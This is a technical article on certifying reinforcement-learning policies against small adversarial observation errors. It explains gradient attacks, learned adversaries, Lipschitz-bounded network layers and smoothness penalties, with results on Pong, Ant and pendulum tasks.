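# Certifying reinforcement-learning policies against small observation errors with Lipschitz bounds and bisimulation representations

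## Policies, observation errors and what a certificate claims

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to make a sequence of decisions. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, receives a reward and observes again. Over many repetitions it learns a policy, a function that maps observations to an action or to probabilities of actions. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and its output can change completely when its input changes by an amount no person would notice. A robustness certificate is a proof that this cannot happen to a given policy for input errors up to a stated size. Lipschitz bounds and bisimulation metrics are both relevant to such proofs. Lipschitz bounds limit how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, and bisimulation metrics help a network keep only the parts of its input that matter to the task.

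### The decision problem

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for every step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

One example is the Atari game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth and a player scores when the other misses. The agent's final score ranges from −21 to +21. The agent receives pixels rather than the positions of the ball and paddles. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), the input is the last four frames, because a single frame would not show which way the ball is moving. Each frame is shrunk to 84 by 84 grey values between 0 and 1, which makes 28,224 numbers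 in total. The actions are paddle movements, and the reward is +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost.

The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, r₀ + gamma·r₁ + gamma²·r₂ + …, where the discount factor gamma is between 0 and 1. With gamma at 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The value of a state is the expected return from that state if the agent follows its policy. The Q-value of a state and an action is the expected return if the agent takes that action in that state and follows the policy afterwards.

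A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates a Q-value for each action and takes the action with the highest value. Suppose that, for one frame of Pong, the network gives "up" a score of 0.80, "stay" 0.74 and "down" 0.31. The paddle goes up. The action margin is the gap between the best and second-best scores, which here is 0.06. The move changes if another action's score exceeds that of "up". Other algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), train the policy directly. The policy's output may be a set of probabilities or, for a robot, a continuous quantity such as the torque on a joint.

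### Errors in what the agent sees

An observation perturbation changes what the agent sees without changing the true state. If someone alters the pixels of a Pong frame, the ball stays where it is, and the game computes the next frame from the ball's real position and the paddle's movement. Similarly, an error in a car's GPS reading doesn't change the car's actual position.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard formulation of this problem, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). It extends an ordinary MDP with a set B(s) of possible observations for each state s and an adversary that picks one of them at each step. The agent acts on the adversary's choice, while rewards and transitions depend on the true state. Work on "robust MDPs" instead covers changes in the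 environment, such as the mass or friction of a robot's parts. A guarantee for one problem does not carry over to the other.

The same paper gives a toy example with three states and two actions. In state 1 only action 2 earns a reward of 1; in states 2 and 3 only action 1 does. With gamma at 0.99, the best ordinary policy has a value of 100 from every state. If an adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one, it can show state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 otherwise. An agent following that best policy then always takes the wrong action and earns nothing. A policy that picks either action with equal probability has a value of 50, with or without the adversary, because it ignores what it observes. A policy that always takes action 1 has a value of 100 from states 2 and 3 but 0 from state 1. With the adversary present, no policy is best from every state, so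 an SA-MDP, unlike an ordinary MDP, may have no optimal policy, at least among policies that use only the current observation.

The toy adversary had unlimited power, but in practice B(s) contains only observations within a small distance epsilon of the true one. Interpreting epsilon requires knowing which norm measures that distance. The l-infinity norm of a perturbation is its largest change in any single input, and the l2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

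Image files usually store brightness in 256 levels, from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, an l-infinity epsilon of 1/255 therefore lets the adversary move every pixel by one grey level, up or down, which no one would see. Across all 28,224 inputs of the Pong agent, those changes can add up to an l2 length of 168/255, or about 0.66, since 168 is the square root of 28,224. An l2 epsilon of 0.66 would also let the adversary change a single pixel by 168 grey levels, from near black to light grey. A certificate in one norm can be converted to the other, but with this many inputs the conversion may shrink the certified radius by a factor of up to 168.

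### How to look for a harmful perturbation

Random noise is the simplest test, but a weak one. Suppose the gap between "up" and "stay" in the Pong frame above is a linear function of the pixel values, with weights of size 0.01 and mixed signs. If every pixel value changes by 1/255 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel and the gap typically shifts by about 0.007, too little to close a margin of 0.06. If each pixel value instead changes by the same amount in whichever direction narrows the gap, the effects add up to about 1.1, roughly 18 times the margin.

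One-step gradient attacks find those directions. The gradient of a nonlinear policy at the current frame gives the weights of a linear approximation. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of a loss that grows as the policy moves away from its preferred action, then shifts every input by epsilon in the direction of the gradient's sign. Huang and colleagues used this attack in 2017 to show for the first time that adversarial inputs, already known from image classification, also work on trained policies. They attacked agents for four Atari games, trained with three algorithms. In many cases an l-infinity epsilon of 0.001 cut the score by half or more. That is a quarter of one grey level, so the perturbation disappears when the frame is saved as an 8-bit image. It is therefore more useful to an attacker who can change the numbers inside the system than to one who holds a picture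 in front of the camera. The attacks also kept much of their effect when computed on a different network trained for the same game.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead of one large one, commonly ten steps of epsilon/10. After each step it recomputes the gradient and clips any part of the perturbation that exceeds epsilon. PGD is usually the stronger attack, but not always. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) measured the share of unattacked return that agents kept over a range of epsilons on a simulated lunar landing. A DQN agent kept 0.79 under the one-step attack and 0.85 under PGD. An agent with continuous actions kept 0.97 and 0.59 respectively, so the one-step attack alone would have made it look almost immune. Both attacks maximise a loss at the current step, and a larger loss there need not mean a lower return.

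A learned adversary is trained to minimise the agent's return directly. Once the policy is fixed, choosing the perturbations is an MDP in which the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains a second network to solve this MDP. The method doesn't need the policy's gradients, but it must run the policy many times. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with an l-infinity epsilon of 0.15 on normalised sensor readings, the PPO agent averaged 5,687 without interference and 5,261 under random noise. The strongest earlier attack reduced the score to 268, and the robot hardly moved. The learned adversary reduced it to −872, and the robot walked the wrong way. Perturbations have this effect because they compound along a trajectory, as each wrong step puts the agent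 in a state from which the next wrong step is worse. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this compounding as the main difference from attacks on classifiers.

### Surviving attacks is not a proof

The worst-case return is no higher than the return under any attack that has been tried, but it may be lower, since a better attack may exist. For example, an agent that Zhang and colleagues trained for robustness in 2020 still scored 3,412 on Ant under the strongest attack of that year, but only 2,511 under the learned adversary of the next. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. Perturbations aimed at the agents' internal predictions did as much damage as those aimed at their actions, and input filters helped little once the attacker took them into account. Mohan and colleagues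 found that some filters did more harm than the attacks. In the lunar landing task, a filter that clips unusual readings lowered the DQN agent's score under the one-step attack from 0.79 to −0.45.

A certificate gives a lower bound on the worst case over every perturbation in the stated set, including those no one has thought of. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents this as the way to end the repeated contest between attackers and defenders. The results of Zhang and colleagues (2020) on two Atari games, with an l-infinity epsilon of 1/255, show both kinds of evidence. The last column gives the action certification rate, the share of actions in a run that are provably the same under any perturbation up to epsilon.

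| Game and agent | Score, no attack | Score, 10-step PGD | Actions certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, plain DQN | 21 | −21 | 0% |
| Pong, trained against PGD | 21 | 21 | 0% |
| Pong, trained with convex relaxation | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| RoadRunner, trained with convex relaxation | 44,638 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

Convex relaxation replaces each non-linear unit of the network with simpler bounds that enclose it, which gives an outer limit on the output over the whole set of perturbations. Attacks alone cannot distinguish the second agent from the third. The second agent's 0% means that nothing was proved, but there is no counterexample either. In RoadRunner, the attack did no harm, yet more than half of the actions lack a proof. The table does not show whether the relaxation is too loose there, harmful perturbations exist that PGD did not find, or the actions can change without lowering the score.

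### Three things a certificate may claim

The first possible claim is that the policy gives the same action at s + δ as at the observation s, for every perturbation δ no larger than epsilon. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) calls the largest such epsilon the robust radius at s. The claim suits games and other tasks with a short list of actions, and it concerns one observation at a time. If it holds at every step of a run, the adversary cannot change any action in that run, so the score stands. The 100% in Pong therefore guarantees the score, but only for the starting conditions that were run. When some steps lack a proof, the number of ways the game might go grows exponentially with the number of those steps. With 20 such steps and two possible actions at each, there are 2²⁰, or more than a million.

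A certificate also guarantees only that the policy's action does not change under small observation errors, not that the action is good. A Pong policy that never moves its paddle would have a certification rate of 100% and lose nearly every game, so the rate is informative only alongside the policy's unattacked score.

For continuous actions the first claim is too strict, because almost any change of input moves a steering angle by some tiny amount. The second claim is that the distance between the policy's outputs at s and at s + δ never exceeds a stated amount U. Whether a given U is harmless depends on the machine and the conditions it operates in. For example, a half-degree change in steering that is harmless in a car park may matter at speed on a narrow bridge.

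The third claim is that the return stays above a lower bound, whatever the adversary does. This is mostly what a user wants to know, and it allows actions to change as long as the outcome remains good. It is also the hardest claim to prove, because the proof has to follow the effects of each altered action through the environment. Wu and colleagues bound the return itself, whereas Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, bound a utility that also penalises variation in the return. Wu and colleagues allow a perturbation of size epsilon at every step, while Li and colleagues allow epsilon for the whole episode. Over 100 steps, the per-step budget permits a total perturbation ten times as large in the l2 norm, so the same epsilon allows a much stronger adversary.

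### The hope behind each tool

A Lipschitz bound is a proven upper limit on the ratio of output change to input change for any two inputs. If a policy network has a bound of 2, a perturbation of size 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.02. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, point out that finding the perturbation that moves the action most is the same calculation as finding the network's sensitivity near that observation. A bound on the sensitivity therefore limits the effect of all such attacks in every state, including states not reached in testing. The hope is that this limit can be built into the network before training and that the network can still play well.

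An encoder is the part of a network that turns the observation into a shorter internal vector, on which the policy then acts. A bisimulation encoder is trained to place states in its internal space according to a bisimulation metric, a distance that is small when two states give similar rewards and lead to similar futures. For example, a game of Pong might have a film of a cheering crowd behind the court. The crowd is a distractor, because it fills most of the pixels but doesn't affect the score or where the ball goes next. Two frames with the same ball and paddles but different crowds should end up at the same point in the internal space, so that no change in the crowd could alter the action. The hope is that the encoder will also remove small perturbations of the pixels, but this is a further step, because the metric compares real states of the game and a maliciously altered frame may resemble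 nothing in the training data.

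## Building a policy network with a known Lipschitz bound

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L·‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y. Any larger number also satisfies the inequality and is a Lipschitz bound. Research on Lipschitz-bounded networks mostly uses the l2 norm for both inputs and outputs.

### Why the exact constant is out of reach

A neural network alternates linear layers with activation functions. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector, the bias. An activation function acts on each number separately. The most common one, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so each ReLU unit is either on or off for a given input. As long as no unit switches, the whole network multiplies its input by a single matrix and adds a constant vector. The spectral norm of a matrix, also called its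 largest singular value, is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. The Lipschitz constant of the network is therefore the largest spectral norm this single matrix can have over all on/off patterns that the network's inputs can produce. With 100 units there may be as many as 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that finding this maximum is NP-hard, even with a single hidden layer. An algorithm that always found it in time polynomial in the size of the network could be used to solve a large class of problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm. They proved this by constructing a network whose Lipschitz constant gives the solution to one of those problems, maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube.

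Good approximations of the Lipschitz constant are also hard to guarantee. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, showed that for the l1 and l-infinity norms, the error factor of any polynomial-time method can grow almost as fast as the network itself, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. With two hidden layers, approximating the constant to within any factor is NP-hard, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025). This follows because it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives a positive output. Adding a ReLU after that output produces a network whose Lipschitz constant is zero exactly when the original output is never positive, and any estimate that is right to within a factor would distinguish zero from non-zero.

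Computing a network's Lipschitz constant remains hard in some cases that might seem easier. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) shows that, even for deep networks with one input and one output, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an error factor below 22/21, about 5%, unless P = NP. Such a network can fold an interval n times, splitting it into 2ⁿ linear pieces. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) extends the hardness to networks that can represent only convex functions.

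These results all concern the worst case over networks. For a policy with two inputs, a fine grid of test points gives a good estimate of the Lipschitz constant. But the grid can miss the point where the policy is steepest, so it gives only a lower bound, and a certificate requires an upper bound. An upper bound that is too high is still safe to use, but one that is ten times the true constant certifies perturbations only a tenth as large.

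### The product of the layers' norms

The simplest upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant comes from bounding each layer separately. For inputs x and y, a linear layer outputs Wx + b and Wy + b, which differ by W(x − y). The length of this difference is at most ‖W‖ times the length of x − y, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of W. ReLU and other common activations have slopes between 0 and 1, so they cannot enlarge a difference. A network with K linear layers therefore multiplies the length of a difference by at most ‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖·…·‖W_K‖. A computer finds each norm quickly, even for large layers.

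A network with two inputs shows how this bound overestimates the Lipschitz constant. Its first layer has the weight matrix diag(2, 1), followed by a ReLU and an output layer with weights (1, 2), so the network computes ReLU(2x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂). The first layer has a spectral norm of 2 and the output layer has a spectral norm of √(1² + 2²) = √5, so the product bound is 2√5, or about 4.47.

Two ReLU units give only four activation patterns to check. If both units are on, the gradient is (2, 2), with length √8, or about 2.83. If one is on, the gradient is (2, 0) or (0, 2), with length 2, and if both are off, it is zero. The true Lipschitz constant is the largest of these lengths, 2.83. Moving the input from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1), a distance of 0.141, raises the output from 4 to 4.4, which is a change of about 2.83 per unit of distance. The product would be exact only if the output layer responded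 most to the direction that the first layer stretches most. Here the first layer stretches x₁ most, but the output layer gives more weight to x₂.

This mismatch recurs at every layer, so the error grows with depth. Scaman and Virmaux trained small networks on data with two inputs, where a grid search comes close to the true constant. With four layers, the product bound was 33 and the grid search gave 6.6. With ten layers, the product bound was 19,248 and the grid search gave 17. In an idealised case, where each layer has one dominant direction and these directions are random, they calculate that every activation layer multiplies the overestimate by about π. This makes the bound about 100 times too large for a network with five linear layers. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) applies a bound of this type to reinforcement-learning policies and proves that setting weights to zero never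 raises it, but warns that the bound can be far from the policy's real sensitivity.

The tightest bounds that a computer can find in polynomial time come from a semidefinite programme, a type of optimisation over matrices. It treats all the layers together and uses the fact that the slope of each activation lies between 0 and 1. For the small network above, the programme reduces to finding the smallest L above 2 with (L² − 4)² ≥ 16, which gives the exact constant, √8. On larger networks the bound is not exact in general, and the programme is practical only for fairly small, fully connected ones (Wang and Manchester, 2023, *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*). The same paper warns that the 2019 paper that introduced the programme wrongly claimed that a less restricted version gives still tighter bounds. A later counterexample disproved this, so a certificate that relies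 on that version is unsound.

### Layers with the bound built in

A designer can also choose the bound first and build the network to respect it. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and multiplying both the input and the output by √L changes the bound to L. Training adjusts free parameters, and a formula converts them into weights that satisfy the bound, so the bound holds throughout training, whatever the data. Imposing the bound on a finished network works badly. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, point out that dividing each layer by its norm shrinks the output range by the product of all the norms.

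Spectral normalisation does this division during training. The layer's weight matrix is W = A/ρ, where A is a free matrix and ρ is its largest singular value. For example, diag(2, 1) becomes diag(1, 0.5), which leaves the first input unchanged and halves the second. Over many layers, most of the signal shrinks this way, and so do the gradients used in training. The true constant also falls well below the bound. With both layers normalised, the small network has a bound of 1 and a true constant of about 0.63. A certifier should check how the software computed ρ. The usual iterative method approaches ρ from below, so if it stops early, the layer's norm can exceed 1. Prach and Lampert therefore classify the guarantee as partial.

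Their own almost-orthogonal layer, known as AOL, avoids the iteration. It multiplies each column of a free matrix P by its own factor, W = PD, where D is diagonal with entries

D_ii = (Σ_j |PᵀP|_ij)^(−1/2).

To prove that ‖W‖ ≤ 1, let v be a vector of length 1, w = Dv, and M = PᵀP. Then ‖PDv‖² = wᵀMw, which is at most Σ_ij |M_ij|·|w_i|·|w_j|. Since 2|w_i||w_j| ≤ w_i² + w_j² and M is symmetric, that sum is at most Σ_i (Σ_j |M_ij|)·w_i². This is at most Σ_i v_i² = 1 by the definition of D.

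For P = diag(2, 1), the factors are 1/2 and 1, so W is the identity matrix, which preserves the length of every input. In general, the bound is exact when the columns of P are orthogonal, and training tends to make them orthogonal because other matrices give outputs with a smaller range. Barbara and colleagues print the formula for D without the minus sign in the exponent. As printed, it would turn diag(2, 1) into diag(4, 1), which has a norm of 4. This is probably a misprint, because the AOL networks in their experiments show no sign of exceeding their bounds.

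Cayley layers make the weight matrix exactly orthogonal, so all its singular values are 1 and it preserves the length of every vector. From a free square matrix P, the layer forms A = P − Pᵀ and then W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. For example, if A has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), W is a rotation by 90 degrees. Every layer requires a matrix inversion, and image-processing (convolutional) layers are restricted in form. The activations between the layers still shrink some vectors, and the bound for the whole network is still a product of the layers' bounds.

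The Sandwich layer, which Wang and Manchester introduced, puts the activation σ between two matrices and bounds all three together:

g(x) = √2·AᵀΨ·σ(√2·Ψ⁻¹Bx + b).

Here Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and A and B satisfy AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. In one dimension, A and B can be cos θ and sin θ. The layer's slope is then at most 2·cos θ·sin θ = sin 2θ, which never exceeds 1.

The argument for larger layers is similar. Let J be the diagonal matrix of the activations' slopes, each between 0 and 1. Diagonal matrices commute, so Ψ and Ψ⁻¹ cancel and the derivative of the layer is 2AᵀJB. Let Q = [A B]. Then QQᵀ = I, and the eigenvalues of QᵀJQ lie between 0 and 1, so the eigenvalues of 2QᵀJQ − I lie between −1 and 1. Since 2AᵀJB is a block of 2QᵀJQ − I, its norm is at most 1.

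Wang and Manchester proved that stacks of Sandwich layers can represent every network that satisfies the semidefinite bound, and no others. A designer can therefore get that bound without solving the semidefinite programme. In a stack, the matrix Aᵀ of one layer combines with the matrix B of the next, and the result may have a norm above 1. In one trained network with a guaranteed bound of 1, the product of the spectral norms was 65.9.

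Wang and Manchester measured how close networks built with each layer type come to their Lipschitz bound. They fitted the networks to a square wave because its vertical jumps require the steepest slope the bound allows for a good fit. The table gives the steepest slope that a search found, as a percentage of the bound.

| Layer type | Bound 1 | Bound 5 | Bound 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 77.2 | 45.2 | 47.9 |
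| Orthogonal | 74.1 | 72.8 | 64.5 |
| Sandwich | 99.9 | 99.3 | 94.0 |

At a bound of 1, the individual layers were all at least 99% tight, so nearly all the looseness for AOL and orthogonal layers came from multiplying their bounds. Sandwich layers also did best on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. With small models of the same design, AOL layers classified 30.4% of the test images correctly, orthogonal layers 48.7% and Sandwich layers 54.2%. Under an l2 attack of size 36/255, the figures fell to 25.1%, 38.6% and 44.3%. Training took about the same time for all three.

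### Swinging up a pendulum

Barbara and colleagues tested whether these differences matter in reinforcement learning. They say spectral normalisation was the only such layer that anyone had tried in a deep reinforcement-learning policy. In their first task, the agent must swing a pendulum upright and hold it there with a torque between −1 and 1 newton-metre. At each step the agent loses reward for the pendulum's angle from upright, the pendulum's speed and, slightly, the torque it uses.

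The experiment compared ordinary networks with Sandwich networks that had various bounds. Ten of each were trained, all with about the same number of parameters. The training settings were tuned only for the ordinary networks, which if anything favours those. Without disturbances, the unconstrained policy scored −153 and the Sandwich policy with a bound of 4 scored −157. When measurements were delayed by 0.1 seconds, the unconstrained policy could not hold the pendulum upright, but the bounded policy could. A delay is a kind of observation error, since the policy acts on where the pendulum was a moment earlier.

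Under an adversarial attack with an l2 size of 0.11, the unconstrained policy also failed, while the bounded one kept the pendulum up with small oscillations. This attack is stronger evidence than most because it used gradients through the simulator to target the total reward directly, instead of the output at each step. Robustness to both delays and attacks declined smoothly as the bound rose, except at a bound of 3, where performance suffered.

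The bound also gives a guarantee that does not require running an attack. With a bound of 4, a perturbation of size 0.11 moves the output by at most 0.44 at every state. Since the torque ranges from −1 to 1, no such perturbation can switch it from one extreme to the other. This does not prove that the pendulum stays upright, because that depends on how the errors accumulate over time.

### Four layer types on Atari Pong

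The second task was Pong from pixels. Barbara and colleagues trained an unconstrained convolutional network (CNN) and networks built from each of the four types of Lipschitz layer at five bounds, with four random initialisations each. The CNN scored 20.1 out of 21 on average. The table gives the other networks' mean scores without perturbation.

| Bound | Spectral normalisation | AOL | Cayley | Sandwich |
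|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −20.2 | −18.9 | 13.6 | 17.5 |
| 10 | −19.4 | −16.9 | 17.8 | 19.5 |
| 20 | −18.7 | −9.3 | 20.0 | 20.2 |
| 60 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| 100 | 14.8 | 8.9 | 20.4 | 20.2 |

Neither spectral normalisation nor AOL ever produced a winning Pong policy at Lipschitz bounds of 20 or below. Pong does not require a larger bound, since Cayley and Sandwich networks win comfortably at 5. Part of the explanation is that the bounds for spectral normalisation and AOL are looser. At a bound of 20, the largest sensitivity a gradient search found was 6.1 for spectral normalisation and 7.6 for AOL, compared with 12.4 for Sandwich and 16.6 for Cayley.

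However, looseness cannot be the whole explanation. At a bound of 100, the measured sensitivity was 42.4 with spectral normalisation and 42.5 with Sandwich layers, yet the scores were 14.8 and 20.2. At a bound of 10, Sandwich layers scored higher than Cayley layers even though their measured sensitivity was lower. Barbara and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of functions that Sandwich layers can represent. Spectral normalisation and AOL also learned much more slowly, which fits the shrinking gradients that Prach and Lampert describe. All the networks used default training settings chosen for CNNs, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

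Robustness was measured by increasing the size of a perturbation until the policy lost on average. The perturbations were random noise and two PGD attacks, one limited in the l2 norm and the other in the l-infinity norm.

| Policy and bound | Random noise | l2 attack | l-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, none | 18.7 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalisation, 60 | 15.0 | 9.8 | 0.21 |
| Spectral normalisation, 100 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
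| AOL, 100 | 23.6 | 42.3 | 1.20 |
| Cayley, 10 | 28.7 | 154 | 1.59 |
| Sandwich, 10 | 35.0 | over 200 | 2.08 |
| Sandwich, 100 | 20.1 | 43.3 | 0.63 |

The Sandwich policy with a bound of 10 withstood larger perturbations than any other policy in all three tests. Its unperturbed score was 0.6 points lower than the CNN's, but an l2 attack had to be more than ten times as large to beat it. The successful l2 attacks on such policies were visible in the picture and seemed to shift the opponent's paddle and hide the ball.

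A low bound does not ensure a robust policy, though. One policy with spectral normalisation had a guaranteed sensitivity limit of 60, far below the CNN's measured sensitivity of 738, but it lost to an l2 attack half as large as the one that beat the CNN. It was barely winning without an attack, so a small drop in score was enough to make it lose.

Barbara and colleagues state no unit for these sizes, but the values make sense only if pixels run from 0 to 255. Farama, which maintains the Atari emulator, documents that range for its frames, and CleanRL, the code library they used for training, scales images to between 0 and 1 itself. If pixels ran from 0 to 1, random noise of size 35 would erase the picture and an l-infinity change of 0.38 would be easy to see, yet Barbara and colleagues describe the attacks that beat the CNN as almost imperceptible. After division by 255, the CNN's 0.38 becomes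 0.0015, close to the 0.001 at which Huang and colleagues saw scores fall by half. The best Sandwich policy's figures become 0.0082 in the l-infinity norm, about two grey levels, and more than 0.78 in the l2 norm.

The choice of pixel scale also affects the certified bound. If the bound of 10 applies to pixels between 0 and 1, an l2 perturbation of 0.78 can move the network's output by up to 7.8. If it applies to raw pixels, the same perturbation has size 200 and can move the output by up to 2,000. Using such a bound in a proof therefore requires knowing which scale the network receives.

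The Pong figures come from attacks, and the authors computed no action certificates. Proving that a given action cannot change requires the action margin at that frame as well as the Lipschitz bound, and they report no margins. Each perturbation size at which an attack succeeded is therefore only an upper limit on what the policy withstands, and a learned adversary that targets the score might succeed with a smaller perturbation.

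### Lipschitz layers in later work

Barbara and colleagues presented their initial study, on two tasks, at a workshop in 2024. Later work has used bounded policies for several purposes. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) divides each layer of a walking robot's policy by its largest singular value. According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), work on humanoid robots mostly uses Lipschitz constraints to suppress jerky motion, and often relies on penalties on the policy's gradient, which encourage smoothness without guaranteeing it. A loose bound may be good enough for smoother motion, because no proof depends on it. The same paper notes that earlier methods typically apply one limit to all directions of the input, although a robot may need to react more strongly to some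 measurements than to others.

*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) applies the idea to policies learned by imitating an expert, and links the policy's Lipschitz constant to a robustness certificate. For perturbations measured in the l-infinity norm, Nie and colleagues use a different architecture, SortNet, whose bound holds directly in that norm. Barbara's doctoral thesis, *Parametrising Neural Feedback Policies with Stability and Robustness Guarantees* (2025), develops another way to construct Lipschitz networks that scales to high-dimensional models. It also describes policies that guarantee that the controller and machine are stable as a combined system, given a model of the machine.

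### When the best policy switches sharply

With any layer type, a Lipschitz bound can hurt performance because the best policy in many control problems is not smooth. The unconstrained pendulum policy switched abruptly from full torque in one direction to full torque in the other, which is optimal without disturbances. A policy with Lipschitz constant L needs an input distance of at least 2/L to go from −1 to 1, which is 0.5 for a bound of 4 and 0.67 for a bound of 3. Over that distance it applies less than full torque, where the optimal policy would not. A small enough bound therefore excludes every good policy, and Barbara and colleagues suggest this is why the results with a bound of 3 were poor.

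The conflict is milder for a policy with discrete actions. Its network outputs a score for each action, and the chosen action can switch abruptly where two smooth scores cross. The bound only limits how fast the action margin grows on either side, so observations close to the crossing stay uncertified. Pixel observations also help. When the ball in Pong moves by a pixel or two, some pixels change from dark to bright, so frames that require different actions tend to be far apart compared with an attack of one grey level. That may be why a policy can still play Pong well with a low bound.

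Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, reply to the objection with a theoretical result that every smooth environment has a smooth policy that is nearly optimal. They call an environment smooth if, for any states s and s′ and any action, the rewards differ by at most L_r·‖s − s′‖ and the absolute differences in next-state probabilities, summed over all possible next states, total at most L_P·‖s − s′‖.

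With rewards between −1 and 1, these conditions imply that Q-values change with the state at a rate of at most L_Q = L_r + gamma·L_P/(1 − gamma). The next step replaces the rule "take the action with the highest Q-value" with a softmax, which gives every action a probability that rises smoothly with its Q-value. When two actions have nearly equal Q-values, the softmax policy mixes them, which loses little value. The theorem states that for any tolerance η > 0, some policy loses at most 2η/(1 − gamma) in value from every state and has action probabilities that change at a rate of at most |A|·log|A|·L_Q/η, where |A| is the number of actions.

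The constants can be large. With two actions, gamma at 0.99, and L_r and L_P both equal to 1, L_Q is 1 + 99 = 100. Suppose a user accepts a loss of 10 in a value that could be at most 100, which sets η to 0.05. The theorem then allows a rate of 2 × 0.693 × 100/0.05, or about 2,770. Two sets of action probabilities can differ by at most 2, so for perturbations above 2/2,770, or about 0.0007, the bound is no tighter than that maximum. Halving the accepted loss doubles the rate. A much smoother policy may exist in a given task, but the theorem does not guarantee that one exists or that training will find it. The formula also requires a finite number of actions, so covering a continuous torque would take further work.

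The assumption that the environment is smooth fails in common cases. Bukharin and colleagues give the example of the simulated lunar lander, where the reward changes gradually in flight and then jumps on landing or crashing. Because such jumps occur in few states, they expect the optimal policy to be smooth in most of the others, but they do not prove this.

Deterministic dynamics are a more serious problem. If an action leads to slightly different next states from s and s′, the differences in transition probability sum to 2, the maximum, however close those next states are. No finite L_P then satisfies the definition. This rules out the pendulum and similar physics simulations without noise, although the paper cites them as natural examples of smooth environments. A definition that accounted for the distance between next states would admit them, but the theorem would need a new proof.

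For non-smooth environments, Bukharin and colleagues argue instead that a sharply switching policy may be optimal with perfect observations but is typically fragile, so a smoother policy can earn more once observations contain errors. The pendulum policy with a bound of 4 is an example. The theorem gives no way to predict which bound such a task will tolerate, so the designer has to train policies at several bounds and compare them with and without perturbations.

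## Smoothness penalties as a substitute for a hard bound

A designer who does not want special layers can keep an ordinary network and discourage sensitivity during training. The training loss becomes

L_RL + λ·R,

where L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, R is a penalty that grows with the policy's sensitivity to its input, and λ is a weight. This works with almost any architecture and takes only a few lines of code. The policy can also remain steep wherever steepness earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty, so no fixed limit holds.

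### Two kinds of penalty

One kind of penalty targets the largest change in the policy's output within a distance epsilon of an observation. Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, used

R = E_s [ max over ‖s̃ − s‖ ≤ epsilon of D(π(s), π(s̃)) ].

The average E_s runs over the states the policy visits, and D measures the difference between two outputs. For a policy that outputs a single action, D is the squared distance between the two actions. Ten steps of projected gradient ascent estimate the inner maximum. The penalty was mainly meant to speed up learning, since similar states of a physical system usually call for similar actions. In simulated swimming and running tasks, the penalised policies lost return more slowly as perturbations grew. The tests generated adversarial perturbations with the same kind of ten-step search as in training,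 so a stronger attack might have done more damage.

Zhang and colleagues derived similar penalties from the SA-MDP in 2020. For a DQN, the penalty at each sampled state s is

max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c },

where a* is the preferred action at s and c is a small positive constant. In the Pong frame where "up" scored 0.80 and "stay" 0.74, suppose the worst perturbation changes these scores to 0.76 and 0.79. The penalty is then 0.03, and training pushes it down until "up" wins by at least c even under that perturbation.

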